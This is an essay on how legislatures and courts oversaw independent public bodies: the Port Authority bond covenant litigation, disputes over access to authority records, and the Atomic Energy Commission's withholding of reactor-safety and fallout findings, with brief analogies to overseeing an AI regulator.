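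The states planned to raise bridge and tunnel tolls, which would discourage driving, and spend the proceeds on trains. Blackmun accepted that these aims were important but found full repeal unnecessary. The states might have exempted only the new toll money from the covenant, raised the limit on losses or made it easier for bondholders to consent. They could also have left the covenant alone and taxed petrol or parking to subsidise the trains.

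Blackmun also found the repeal unreasonable because the problem was not new. Officials had discussed the authority's role in passenger transport since 1922, and it was well known in 1962 that commuter trains lost money. Concern about pollution and energy had grown since then, but Blackmun considered this a change "of degree, and not of kind". He contrasted the case with *El Paso v. Simmons* (1965), in which the Court had let Texas set a five-year limit on the right of defaulting buyers to reclaim state land. The old Texas law had given speculators windfalls that legislators never foresaw.

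Justice William Brennan dissented because he thought the decision gave too much power to past legislatures. He argued that voters' ability to remove politicians means little if those politicians can "perpetuate their policies simply by locking them into binding contracts". He also believed that the framers had meant the clause mainly for private contracts, and that for a century the Court had let states override their own agreements to protect public welfare.

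Brennan also considered the majority's alternatives unrealistic. Federal law required tolls on interstate bridges to be "reasonable and just". If the authority could not spend the extra toll money on trains, the money would build up in reserve, and federal officials might have to disallow the toll increase. More generally, a court can always think of some other policy that a legislature might have tried.

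This last objection is hard to answer. A state can nearly always raise a tax instead of breaking a promise, so a court that counts taxation as an alternative will rarely find a breach necessary. But Blackmun's argument about foresight is stronger than Brennan allowed. The states had offered investors protection against future pressure to pay for loss-making trains, then cited that pressure as their reason for withdrawing the protection. Lenders get very little value from a promise that states can break on those grounds.

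Chief Justice Warren Burger cast the fourth vote but read the test even more strictly. He thought a state had to show that breaking the promise was essential and that, when it made the contract, it could not have known how the promise would affect its aims. He also stressed that the Court had not approved any of the milder changes it suggested, so a legislature could pass a more moderate amendment and still lose in court.

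### Whether the repeal hurt bondholders

The trial judge found that the authority's bonds fell in price after the repeal and stayed low for some months. By the trial in February 1975, the price gap between them and similar Massachusetts port bonds had returned to its earlier level. The bank's witnesses attributed the recovery to traders who had bet on a fall and now had to buy the bonds back. They also said the market had become so thin that a large holder could not sell without pushing the price down.

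Other evidence pointed to little lasting harm. Credit agencies rated the bonds A before the covenant, while it was in force and after both repeals. The authority had not missed a payment, and its yearly net revenue had risen from $68 million in 1961 to $137 million in 1973. The 1958 certification rule still protected bondholders, as did a rule that barred the authority from issuing new bonds of the main type unless its net revenue was at least 1.3 times its highest future yearly debt payment.

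Still, the covenant had some value to buyers. An insurance company's investment officer testified to relying on it, and said that without it the company might still have bought the bonds, but at a much lower price. Market prices after the repeal may also understate the loss, since investors knew that the courts might restore the covenant. The evidence therefore suggests that the repeal made the bonds slightly less secure, rather than seriously threatening repayment.

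Blackmun did not try to measure the bondholders' loss, because New Jersey had offered no compensation. Brennan found it odd that bondholders who might have recovered little or nothing in a suit for damages could block a transport policy for two states.

### How a state can still change course

Contract rights are a form of property, and a state can take property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Blackmun pointed out that New Jersey still had this option. If the bondholders' loss really was small, buying out the covenant might have been cheap.

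| Method | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal for future bonds | A new law | Older bonds keep the promise, perhaps for decades |
| Bondholders' consent | 60 per cent for the 1962 covenant | Hard to organise, and holders may want higher interest |
| Early repayment | Cash or new bonds, and terms that allow it | The authority may have to wait years for the right to repay |
| Compensation | Payment of the promise's fair value | The value may be hard to prove |
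| Repeal for existing bonds | A law that a court finds reasonable and necessary | The state may lose, as New Jersey did |

A state also cannot contract away certain powers, which lawyers call reserved powers. Mississippi sold a company a 25-year charter to run a lottery, then banned lotteries the next year. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court upheld the ban because no legislature could bargain away its successors' power to protect public morals. Two years earlier, the Court had let an Illinois village shut out a fertiliser company that had a 50-year charter, because the business was a nuisance to residents.

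Blackmun treated the 1962 covenant differently because it was "purely financial". It restricted how the authority could spend certain money, and courts had long held states to their debts. He added that a state that had promised bondholders to keep a facility open could still close it for health or safety reasons. Brennan thought this distinction artificial, since a ban on paying for cleaner transport can affect public health as much as a ban on regulation can. His objection is strong, but some distinction of this kind is necessary. Without one, governments either could not borrow on firm terms or could sell exemptions from their safety laws.

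Courts also read public promises narrowly. In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), the owners of a Boston toll bridge argued that their charter implied a monopoly, but the Supreme Court let the state authorise a rival bridge because the charter did not explicitly grant a monopoly. Section 563 leaves less room for a narrow reading because it names bridges and maps boundaries.

In 1978 the Supreme Court used the clause again to strike down a Minnesota pension law, but it then became more lenient. In *Energy Reserves Group v. Kansas Power & Light* (1983), it let Kansas limit gas prices despite private supply contracts. In *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), it upheld a Minnesota law that automatically removes a former spouse as the beneficiary of a life insurance policy. Both cases concerned private contracts, so neither overturned the stricter test for a state's own debts. Governments sometimes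 win even under that test. In *Buffalo Teachers Federation v. Tobe* (2006), a federal appeals court upheld a temporary wage freeze for Buffalo's public employees during a financial crisis, although the freeze broke the city's agreements with their unions.

### Promises by the federal government

The Contract Clause begins "No State shall", so it does not bind Congress. Federal promises have other protections. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not simply repudiate its own bonds, which had promised payment in gold, though the bondholder who sued recovered nothing.

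*United States v. Winstar* (1996) shows how a broken federal promise can be expensive. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthier institutions and investors to take over failing lenders. In return, the regulators let the buyers count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill toward their required capital. Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989. Three of the institutions sued. By then, regulators had seized two of them for having too little capital.

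Seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, but the 1989 law stayed in force. Justice David Souter, writing for four of the seven, reasoned that the regulators had promised that the government would bear the cost if Congress changed the rules, not that Congress would leave the rules alone.

This precedent is more relevant to a federal AI regulator, which would probably have no bondholders. Suppose the regulator persuades a company to build a secure data centre by agreeing to cover its losses if safety rules change within ten years. Congress could still tighten the rules, but the government might have to compensate the company, and the expected cost could discourage legislators from acting. An ordinary licence or policy statement would carry much less risk of such a payment, because courts are reluctant to interpret either as a promise to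 cover losses from rule changes.

### When a promise outlasts its majority

A state's promise is most likely to survive a change of government if the statute clearly makes it a contract and private parties have given something in return. Those parties also need the right to sue and enough at stake to make suing worthwhile. The promise is safer if it concerns money than if it restricts the state's power to protect health or safety. It is also safer if the legislators who made it could foresee the pressure to break it, and if their successors can reach their goal without breaking it.

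A promise to bondholders lasts only until the bonds it covers are repaid. It can continue indefinitely only if the authority keeps borrowing and legislators keep extending the promise to new bonds. A later majority can stop extending the promise at any time, or end it sooner by buying out the bondholders if it is willing to find the money.

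## How authorities kept records and expertise from their overseers

A legislature free to change an authority's founding law still has to know what needs changing, and much of that information is in the authority's own files. Suppose an authority asks legislators to approve a $50 million bus terminal. It might refuse to show them its traffic forecasts. It might hand over the forecasts, knowing nobody in the legislature can check them. Or it might share everything, but only in a report that compares five sites for the terminal and omits the option of running more buses through the old one.

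Withheld records, a lack of expertise and studies that were never done need different remedies. A subpoena, a legally binding order to produce papers or testify, can overcome an authority's refusal. But it doesn't help a legislature that has no engineers to read the papers, and it can't produce a study that the authority never did.

### The fight over the Port Authority's files

In December 1959 the Port Authority announced that it wanted to build a jet airport at the Great Swamp in Morris County, New Jersey. The site was apparently outside the district where the authority could operate. New Jersey's members of Congress asked Emanuel Celler, a Brooklyn Democrat who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, to investigate. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to agreements between states, and Congress had reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" its consent to the Port Authority's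 founding agreements.

Celler asked for the authority's files in March 1960, as Judge Youngdahl recounted in *United States v. Tobin* (1961). The authority showed his investigators only papers already public. On 1 June the House gave the committee subpoena power, and two weeks later a subcommittee served a subpoena on Tobin, the authority's executive director. The governors of New York and New Jersey asked the subcommittee for time to meet with it. After it refused, the governors told the authority's commissioners to direct Tobin not to comply. On 29 June Tobin produced some of the papers and withheld the rest.

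| Subject | What Tobin produced | What he withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and structure | By-laws, organisation manuals, rules and regulations | Nothing |
| Finances | Annual financial reports | Internal financial reports, budget analyses, internal audits and consultants' reports |
| Board meetings | Minutes | Agendas and staff reports to the commissioners |
| Letters and memos | Nothing | Communications about contracts, property, bond sales and rail policy |

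Tobin also offered to answer any question about the authority in person. But the minutes recorded only the board's decisions, and the subcommittee wanted the staff reports to see whether the board had ignored its staff's advice on matters that affected federal interests.

In August the House cited Tobin for contempt of Congress by 190 votes to 60, according to Inside Climate News' *Is There a Legal Precedent for Fighting Lamar Smith Subpoenas?*. It also cited two other officials, but prosecutors charged only Tobin.

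### Celler's case and the states' reply

In *Congress, Compacts, and Interstate Authorities*, Celler listed the complaints his committee had received, while acknowledging that he was a party to the dispute. Critics alleged that the authority pooled its tolls instead of lowering the toll on each crossing as that crossing paid for itself. They also accused it of awarding contracts without competition and operating outside its district, and said no government agency had ever done a comprehensive, independent audit of its operations.

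Celler's best evidence came from five days of hearings in late 1960. Because his subcommittee didn't have the authority's papers, it had searched the files of companies that did business with the authority. Tobin did not correctly recall paying insurance commissions to a broker who did no work until the subcommittee produced an insurance agency's files. He also denied having lobbied bankers against the 1959 commuter-train plan until the subcommittee produced his letter. Other witnesses from the authority said nobody could calculate the debt costs of a single facility, but the Army Corps of Engineers had a document in which the authority had calculated them for the George Washington Bridge. None of this proved serious wrongdoing, but it showed that Tobin's offer to answer questions was a poor substitute for the files.

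New York and New Jersey replied that the authority already had overseers. Each governor could veto any board action within ten days of receiving the minutes, and each state's budget official could audit the authority. Tobin's lawyers argued that a congressional committee with access to internal memos would end up dictating decisions. They also warned that staff would write less candidly and that states would avoid creating joint agencies. Both states supported Tobin in court, as did 21 others.

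The dispute was therefore partly about federal power. Tobin told the court that he was giving a New Jersey legislative inquiry "every scrap of paper" it asked for, so he was refusing Congress access that he gave a state. The case is thus weak evidence that the authority had escaped its own states. But his cooperation with New Jersey also undermines the claim that the papers had to stay private, as does a 1952 letter in which he offered a congressional committee full access to the authority's records. Youngdahl also found that the governors' instructions endorsed a position Tobin already held and had encouraged them to take.

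### The conviction and its reversal

Youngdahl convicted Tobin on 15 June 1961. He found that Congress's need for the papers outweighed the harm that disclosure might do. Congress had never fully investigated the authority in the authority's forty years, and Celler's committee had originally offered to sift the papers at the authority's offices. Youngdahl imposed the minimum sentence, a $100 fine and 30 days in jail, which he would suspend if Tobin complied. Tobin had already agreed to hand over the papers if he lost the case in the end.

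A federal appeals court reversed the conviction a year later. Bastian (1962), in *Tobin v. United States*, based the decision on the wording of the House resolutions, which let the committee investigate the "activities and operations" of interstate compacts. A broad reading would have forced the court to settle the constitutional questions of whether Congress could withdraw its consent to a compact and whether it could demand a state agency's internal papers. Bastian therefore read the words narrowly, as covering only what the authority had done. Tobin had already supplied that information. The papers he withheld "related only to the why of Authority activity", so the committee had no power to demand them.

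The court left both constitutional questions open for a future case in which the House had clearly authorised such a deep inquiry. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. In 2016 two state attorneys general cited the decision when they resisted subpoenas from another House committee. Inside Climate News, reporting on that dispute, greatly overstated the 1962 decision when it said the court had ruled that the federal government has no authority to meddle in a state agency's affairs. Bastian wrote that Congress had "abundant authority" to regulate bodies like the Port Authority through its other powers, such as its power over interstate commerce.

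Separating "what" from "why" was a sensible way to avoid a constitutional ruling, but it would be a bad general rule for oversight. An overseer who knows only which contractor a board chose cannot tell whether the choice was reasonable.

### What published accounts leave out

New Jersey's own inquiry shows what a legislature can learn with full access and professional help. The inquiry took more than two years and included six public hearings with about fifty witnesses, according to the New Jersey Senate's *Report of Special Senate Investigating Committee*. The committee also hired the accounting firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, which examined the authority's finances for about four months. The firm found the authority's information substantially accurate and its published reports fair, but warned that the reports were not meant to show whether the authority was profitable.

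A reader could not easily tell which facilities made money, because the authority pooled their income to repay its debt. Suppose an authority has a bridge that cost $40 million and earns $10 million a year before debt payments, and a bus terminal that cost $60 million and earns $2 million. The authority must pay lenders $8 million a year for the two. If accountants divide that payment according to what each facility cost, the terminal's share is $4.8 million and it loses $2.8 million a year. If they divide it according to what each facility earns, the terminal's share is about $1.3 million and it makes a profit of about $0.7 million.

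The accountants said any such division rested on "arbitrary assumptions". This partly supports the witnesses who had told Celler's subcommittee they could not calculate the debt costs of a single facility. But legislators deciding whether to approve another terminal need to know how the estimated costs change with the assumptions. Youngdahl had cited the authority's assumptions about profitability as one reason Congress needed its internal papers.

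William Morrison, who led the accountants' work, explained its limits in the New Jersey Senate's *Public Hearing* (1962). His firm had checked the authority's testimony and data but had not certified its annual report. He had also noticed that the authority might technically avoid two rules about its reserves by issuing short-term debt, although another rule protecting its credit might prevent this. He called the rules "quite tricky", and a senator who read only the annual report would probably have missed this possible loophole.

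The senators' instructions included studying whether the authority's surplus could pay for an airport in southern New Jersey. The committee's chairman, Frank Farley, came from that region and wanted the airport there. The authority therefore had some reason to fear that an overseer with full access would use that access to push a favourite project.

### Who could audit, and what they did

Three weeks after Tobin's conviction, New York's highest court decided a dispute over Triborough's files. The New York Post had asked to inspect the authority's books, minutes and contracts. Triborough called the request a "fishing expedition", according to the trial court's decision in *New York Post Corp. v. Moses* (New York Supreme Court, 1960). An intermediate court had unanimously sided with the newspaper.

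The highest court reversed that ruling in *New York Post Corp. v. Moses*, holding that Triborough's files were not public records because the authority was neither a public office nor an agent of the city (Burke, 1961). Chief Judge Desmond dissented, citing a law that let a city's taxpayers see the papers of any board acting for the city. Judge Fuld agreed and thought that a second law also gave newspapers access. Later disclosure laws gave the public broader rights.

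Burke denied that the ruling left Triborough unsupervised. The state and city comptrollers could investigate it, and so could the mayor, the chairmen of the legislature's two finance committees and the State Commission of Investigation. The bondholders' trustee had similar powers.

There is much less evidence that these officials used their powers to question major decisions. Burke listed who could investigate but cited no actual investigation. Youngdahl described the two states' right to audit the Port Authority only as a "potential ability" to check on it. The city comptroller's early audits of Triborough's payments could detect an inflated bill but could not determine whether a bridge was needed.

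Barring the newspaper also made the officials' work harder. Reporters and outside engineers could have read contracts that an overworked comptroller's office had no time to examine. Public access cannot replace an official audit, because a newspaper can't compel witnesses to explain the records, but reporters can suggest where auditors should look.

### Permanent engineers and finished plans

An authority with a steady income can keep its engineers between projects and have them draw up plans before anyone has agreed to build. A city that has to cut its budget in a bad year may have neither the staff nor the plans. Suppose the state offers New York City $20 million for a new road, but the city must submit a design within six months. Triborough already has drawings and a cost estimate for one route. The mayor prefers another route, which would need a year of surveys. The mayor can legally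 reject Triborough's plan, but the city would then lose the money.

Triborough could also help pay for the roads it wanted. The Daily News (1953) reported that the city might be unable to keep paying its share of a highway programme costing $60 million a year, and that Triborough would cover some of the construction costs for an indefinite period. This report and the long list of publicly funded roads in the authority's 1945 announcement are good evidence, independent of Caro, that the city had come to rely on Triborough for its road programme.

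Caro made a stronger claim. He argued that mayors could hardly do without Moses, because only his organisation had plans ready when money became available, and that Moses used this advantage to decide what the city built. This account rests mainly on Caro. Building the Skyline also describes Moses as deeply entrenched at Triborough's headquarters after the war, but it is summarising Caro's portrait and so does not provide independent confirmation.

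Moses may not have had a monopoly on expertise. The city's own engineers had planned the original Triborough Bridge. The Daily News reported that opponents of one highway route lost mainly because leading highway planners agreed with Moses that big roads should run into congested areas, not around them. A mayor who hired independent engineers in 1953 might have received much the same advice.

Elected governments also had weaknesses that the authorities did not create. In *New York*, Danielson and Doig (1982) found that the region's many separate governments made it hard for senior officials to weigh a project's jobs against its environmental harm. They thought an agency somewhat insulated from competing local demands might have advantages. If they are right, it would have been a mistake to weaken the authorities' engineering departments and better to give elected officials some analysts of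 their own.

### How the airport reports narrowed the choice

The airport plan that provoked Celler's inquiry is also the clearest case of an authority limiting the options that officials saw. The New York Review of Books describes "battalions" of engineers, designers and planners under Tobin at the Port Authority. *Grappling with Capacity Problems at the Airports* (Plotch and Nelles, 2023) examines the nine reports that the authority issued between 1959 and 1969 in favour of a fourth major airport. The authority compared 17 sites in 1961 and 23 in 1966, but none of its reports explained how the existing airports could work more efficiently.

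Small private and charter planes were one obvious problem, because they used the runways at the busiest times. In August 1966 they made up more than half the planes at LaGuardia between 5 and 8 p.m. but carried only about 5 per cent of the passengers. Ten airlines had argued the year before that moving half of the small planes elsewhere would postpone the need for a new airport until at least 1980. The authority replied that only 15 per cent of the small planes could move, and called the airlines' study "specious, unrealistic and unworkable".

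A legislator without technical staff could hardly have judged who was right, especially since the airlines would gain if fewer small planes used the airports. In 1968 the authority finally raised its minimum fee for takeoffs and landings from $5 to $25. Use by small planes fell by about 40 per cent, which suggests the airlines were closer to the truth.

The authority had predicted that its airports could not handle the traffic of 1975. They served 39 million passengers that year with only one more runway than in 1959. Larger jets and better air traffic control accounted for much of the improvement, and the authority could not have foreseen all of it. Federal rules also made it hard to favour large planes over small ones directly. But the authority could have tried a higher fee much earlier, and its reports should at least have considered the idea.

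Despite its reports, the authority did not get its airport. Two New Jersey governors opposed its proposed sites, and in 1968 Congress protected the Great Swamp as wilderness. Elected officials could still reject the authority's proposals, but for most of a decade its reports gave them little help in finding a better alternative.

### What useful access requires

An overseer needs the raw records behind a decision, including forecasts, rejected alternatives and staff advice, because minutes and annual reports leave most of this out. Candour deserves some protection, so auditors could read sensitive memos at the authority's offices and publish only what their findings required, much as Celler's committee first proposed. Records under official secrecy, which later shielded much of the Atomic Energy Commission's work, would need stricter arrangements.

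The overseer also needs staff who can interpret the records. Accountants could tell New Jersey's senators whether the Port Authority's figures were accurate, but the senators would have needed aviation engineers to judge whether the airports were really full. A legislature supervising an AI oversight body would have a similar problem if it saw only a list of models that had passed their safety tests. It would need the test results and someone who can judge whether the tests were hard enough.

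Deadlines matter because delay can make access useless. Celler first asked for the files in March 1960, and the court case did not end until November 1962. By then the two states had authorised the Port Authority to take over the Hudson tubes and build the World Trade Center. A law could give an authority, say, 30 days to produce papers and require a judge to rule quickly on any that are disputed.

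Finally, refusal must carry a **penalty**. Both Youngdahl and Bastian disliked using a criminal trial to settle a dispute between governments, since it made one official risk jail to test a legal question. They urged Congress to consider letting courts decide such disputes through declaratory judgments, which settle the parties' rights without convicting anyone. An authority that still refused to comply after losing in court would need to be penalized. Drivers would ultimately pay any fines through their tolls, so it might be better to stop the authority from borrowing for new projects until it hands over the papers.

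## How the Atomic Energy Commission combined promotion, regulation and secrecy

The Atomic Energy Commission ran American nuclear policy from 1947 to 1975. It had no tolls or bondholders, and Congress funded it. The president appointed its five commissioners, and one congressional committee had a legal right to full information about its work. Celler had no comparable right at the Port Authority. Even so, the commission kept unwelcome findings about reactor accidents and fallout from the public for years.

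### One agency and one committee

Congress created the commission in 1946, mainly to make and test nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then made it responsible for promoting and regulating a civilian nuclear industry. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the agency that now regulates reactors, the commission went on to subsidise nuclear companies, supply them, publicise their work, inspect them and judge disputes about their licences.

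Federal law also classed information about nuclear weapons, nuclear fuel and nuclear power as "restricted data", which was secret from the moment anyone produced it until the commission chose to release it. The commission had released most civilian reactor research by the 1960s, so these rules were rarely the reason outsiders could not read a particular safety report. They had more effect on who could oversee the agency.

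The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the commission. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes its unusual powers. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and no other committee could see restricted data. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he learned how many nuclear weapons the military had and where it kept them only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

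The committee's members mostly wanted what the commission wanted. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, two scholars who studied the committee in 1961, thought its defining feature was a "positive sense of mission" to develop nuclear power. The committee also helped make the policies it oversaw, which left it badly placed to investigate them later. Representative Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 that it was unclear which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

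### The accident study that nobody published

In 1957 the commission published WASH-740, a study of the worst accident that a large reactor might have. Scientists at its Brookhaven laboratory began updating the study in 1964 because Congress would soon consider renewing the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would pay for much of the damage from a nuclear accident. Reactors had grown larger since 1957, and the new study assumed that all the safety systems failed. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the worst-case estimates from both studies.

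| | 1957 study | 1965 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |

At a meeting on 16 December 1964, a Brookhaven scientist told officials that such an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania. The officials hoped to balance this with evidence that an accident was very unlikely. But the consultants they hired had records from only a combined 1,500 years of reactor operation. The most they could say with 95 per cent confidence was that the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one reactor was no more than 1 in 500.

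The good record proved little. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 500 per reactor-year, the probability of 1,500 reactor-years without one would be (1 − 1/500)^1500, or about 5 per cent. A clean record of that length can therefore rule out risks higher than 1 in 500, but it can't rule out risks that are much lower. The consultants believed that the real risk was smaller, and some experts guessed it was as low as one in a billion, but nobody had the data to choose between these figures.

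Clifford Beck, who led the work for the commission, suggested publishing a short summary without numbers, followed by a detailed report some months later. He showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, whose members urged him not to release the results. One commissioner, John Palfrey, wanted to publish. He pointed out that the commission was telling Congress the risk was too large for manufacturers to bear. Yet it was also considering reactors in cities, which implied that the risk was small enough for residents to bear.

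Palfrey lost. The commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, cleared a draft letter with Representative Chet Holifield, the Joint Committee's chairman. The final two-page letter, dated 18 June 1965, acknowledged that damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimates but gave no figures. When David Pesonen, an anti-nuclear campaigner, asked for the update, Palfrey himself replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". The commission did not release the papers until 1973.

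Walker calls the decision to suppress the estimates "inept as well as ill-advised", but partly defends it on the grounds that the study contained no important new science, since engineers already knew that a larger reactor could do more harm if every safeguard failed. Engineers therefore lost little, but legislators were deciding how much of the cost of an accident the public should bear, and the estimate of $17 billion was directly relevant to that decision.

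### The hearings on emergency cooling

The radioactive material in a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so, or the fuel may melt through the steel vessel that holds it. In late 1970, engineers in Idaho tested a small model of such a system, and escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe.

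The model was too crude to prove that real systems would fail. But its results contradicted the computer programs engineers had used to design those systems, and the commission had dozens of reactors to license. On 29 June 1971 the commission adopted interim safety rules that every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet. That month it also cancelled experiments at Oak Ridge, its laboratory in Tennessee. Fuel rods there had begun to swell and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the maximum the new rules allowed.

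*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a book chapter written soon after these events and sympathetic to the critics, describes how the staff's doubts became public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned the rules in hearings on individual reactors. In December 1971 the board considering one of these reactors, Indian Point 2 in New York, told the commission that it had serious doubts too. The commission then moved the whole question to a national hearing, which opened in January 1972.

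The commission had several advantages at the hearing. Its own employees made up the board, according to Ford and Kendall (1974), the economist and the physicist who led the critics' technical work. The critics could not subpoena documents or witnesses. The commission's panel of expert advisers also did not attend. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), the panel asked that the public receive its advice only in written reports that represented a consensus. That policy hid disagreement within the panel, where three of the members who knew most about emergency cooling had concerns about the rules.

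The critics obtained the staff's internal memos by threatening to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and other papers arrived in unmarked envelopes. In one memo, dated four weeks before the commission adopted the rules, Morris Rosen, who headed a technical branch, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, warned that the computer results were too uncertain to support licensing. Colmar later called the rules "a triumph of hope over reason". One of the commission's lawyers accidentally gave the critics a list of tips for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

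Several witnesses disagreed anyway. Norman Lauben, who had served on the task force that wrote the rules, testified that if one variable in the calculations were 20 per cent lower, an approved cooling system might fail to prevent a meltdown. Others said that measurements could easily be wrong by that much. The head of the task force disagreed with Lauben but conceded that he understood the problem better. P. L. Rittenhouse, whose fuel-rod experiments the commission had cancelled, read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns.

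Much of the trouble came from the office of Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development and also controlled safety research. Curtis Haire, who managed that research for a contractor in Idaho, testified that his laboratory had to remove nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw admitted to censoring reports in this way, arguing that they should contain facts, not speculation. Rosen and Haire both lost their posts and were given other jobs, though officials denied that Haire's move was a reprisal.

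The commission's new chairman, James Schlesinger, asked the director of Oak Ridge to tell his scientists to testify "fully and without reservation". But in autumn 1972, before the hearing had finished, the commission told its local boards to ignore the cooling question and go ahead with licensing 17 plants. In December 1973 it adopted slightly stricter rules, which Kendall considered largely "cosmetic".

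A federal appeals court later sided with the commission on the immediate risk, upholding its refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, according to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The hearings established that many of the commission's own experts were much less confident than its official position implied, but they did not establish that the reactors were unsafe.

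### The dead sheep in Utah

The commission also tested nuclear weapons in Nevada, and fallout from two explosions in spring 1953 drifted over grazing land. Of 11,710 sheep in the area, 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died that spring and summer. The commission investigated and announced in January 1954 that radiation had not killed the sheep. The owners sued the government. In 1956 Judge Sherman Christensen found that officials had been negligent in monitoring the tests, but he accepted the expert evidence that something else had killed the sheep.

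Congressional hearings in 1979 revealed new documents, and the owners returned to the same judge. In *Bulloch v. United States*, Christensen (1982) found that the government had committed fraud on the court, meaning misconduct that corrupts the judicial process itself. He relied mainly on three kinds of evidence.

- **A study of lambs.** Commission researchers had fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes, some of which gave birth to small, weak or stillborn lambs, much like those in Utah. The government's report comparing the Utah sheep with the experimental ones mentioned this work only in footnotes.
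- **Pressure on witnesses.** Robert Thompsett, a veterinarian, had at first blamed radiation. An army veterinarian helping with the government's defence sent him a "model letter" withdrawing that opinion, and Thompsett signed it with minor changes.
- **Evasive answers.** The owners asked whether anyone in the investigation had disagreed with the commission's report. The government replied that it knew of nobody who "now disagrees".

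Christensen ordered a new trial. He found no broad conspiracy and thought the officials had acted to protect the weapons tests, not for personal gain. But he stressed that the commission and its associates had "a virtual monopoly of knowledge" about radiation.

A federal appeals court reversed him by five votes to two. Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, wrote for the majority that the owners could have obtained all the data before the first trial. They had the veterinarians' early reports and could have used the footnotes to find the lamb experiments. The experimental ewes had developed thyroid damage, which the Utah ewes lacked, so experts had a scientific reason to treat the similarity between the lambs as a coincidence. The witnesses also denied that anyone had pressured them.

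Judge Monroe McKay dissented, arguing that the important question was whether officials had tried to make the evidence harder to find, not whether more diligent owners could have found it. He also thought the majority should have deferred to the judge who had heard the witnesses and knew what had persuaded him in 1956.

The reversal means the case does not legally establish fraud, and neither decision settled what killed the sheep. But the commission had caused the fallout, directed the investigation, paid for much of the research and helped prepare the government's defence. Ranchers who doubted its conclusions had few independent experts to ask, even if every relevant paper was technically available.

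### The case for secrecy and a powerful committee

Some secrecy was necessary. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and publishing weapon designs would have helped other countries build bombs. Detailed fallout measurements can also reveal something about a bomb. But these risks do little to justify withholding an estimate of accident damage or playing down the birth weights of lambs.

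There is also a serious case for defending the Joint Committee. In the 1950s it fought the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, when he withheld information from it. His successor, John McCone, won confirmation only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how the agency should work. From 1951 the commission had to give the committee 30 days' notice before sharing restricted data with another country. The committee sometimes passed on public criticism. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1967) wrote to Seaborg asking the commission to answer a critic's questions about licensing.

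The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was still regarded well enough in 2004 that the 9/11 Commission suggested it as a model for overseeing intelligence agencies. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) reports that the investigators wanted one panel with expertise and control over both policy and spending. The Joint Committee's record supports part of this argument, since it could extract information that other committees could not. But it used its power mostly to push for faster nuclear development, and it was a weak overseer when the Atomic Energy Commission was not cautious enough about safety.

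### How control returned

A court made the first major correction. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The commission had largely confined itself to radiation, according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), and planned to rely on other agencies' standards for problems such as water pollution. Opponents of a reactor on Chesapeake Bay challenged the commission's rules.

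On 23 July 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Wright (1971) ruled that courts could make agencies follow the procedures of the National Environmental Policy Act. He wrote that the commission had to weigh the costs and benefits of each reactor itself, and could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for objectors to raise environmental problems. He called its deference to other agencies a "total abdication of responsibility". Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) described the ruling as a warning to every federal agency. The ruling also gave local opponents a way to challenge the commission without security clearances or the Joint Committee's help.

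Outside scientists provided a second way. Ford and Kendall readily admitted that the commission's engineers knew more about cooling systems than they did. Kendall told the hearing that the trouble with these experts was "that they are not heard". The commission could not reassign Ford and Kendall, so they could repeat the engineers' doubts in public.

The Joint Committee was slower to respond. In May 1972 Senator Howard Baker, one of its members, proposed taking safety research away from Shaw, but senior members and Schlesinger defended the existing arrangement. A year later Dixy Lee Ray, the commission's next chair, made the change, and Shaw soon resigned at her request.

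In autumn 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that abolished the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now recovers most of its budget from fees, took over its licensing and safety work, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over its development work. That October the House also told another committee to review civilian nuclear programmes, which began to end the Joint Committee's monopoly. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees (U.S. Congress, 1977).

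### Why both reforms were necessary

The commission's conflicting tasks gave its leaders a motive to withhold bad news. In 1965 they feared that Brookhaven's estimates would slow the growth of nuclear power, which would have mattered much less to an agency that only licensed reactors. The conflict also affected spending. The reporter Robert Gillette found that from 1965 to 1968 the commission diverted or left unspent $12 million, or 8.5 per cent, of the money Congress had voted for reactor safety research. Some of it went to Shaw's favoured project, a new type of reactor that would produce more fuel than it used. Annual appropriations did not prevent this, because they work as a check only if someone in Congress examines how the money is spent and objects.

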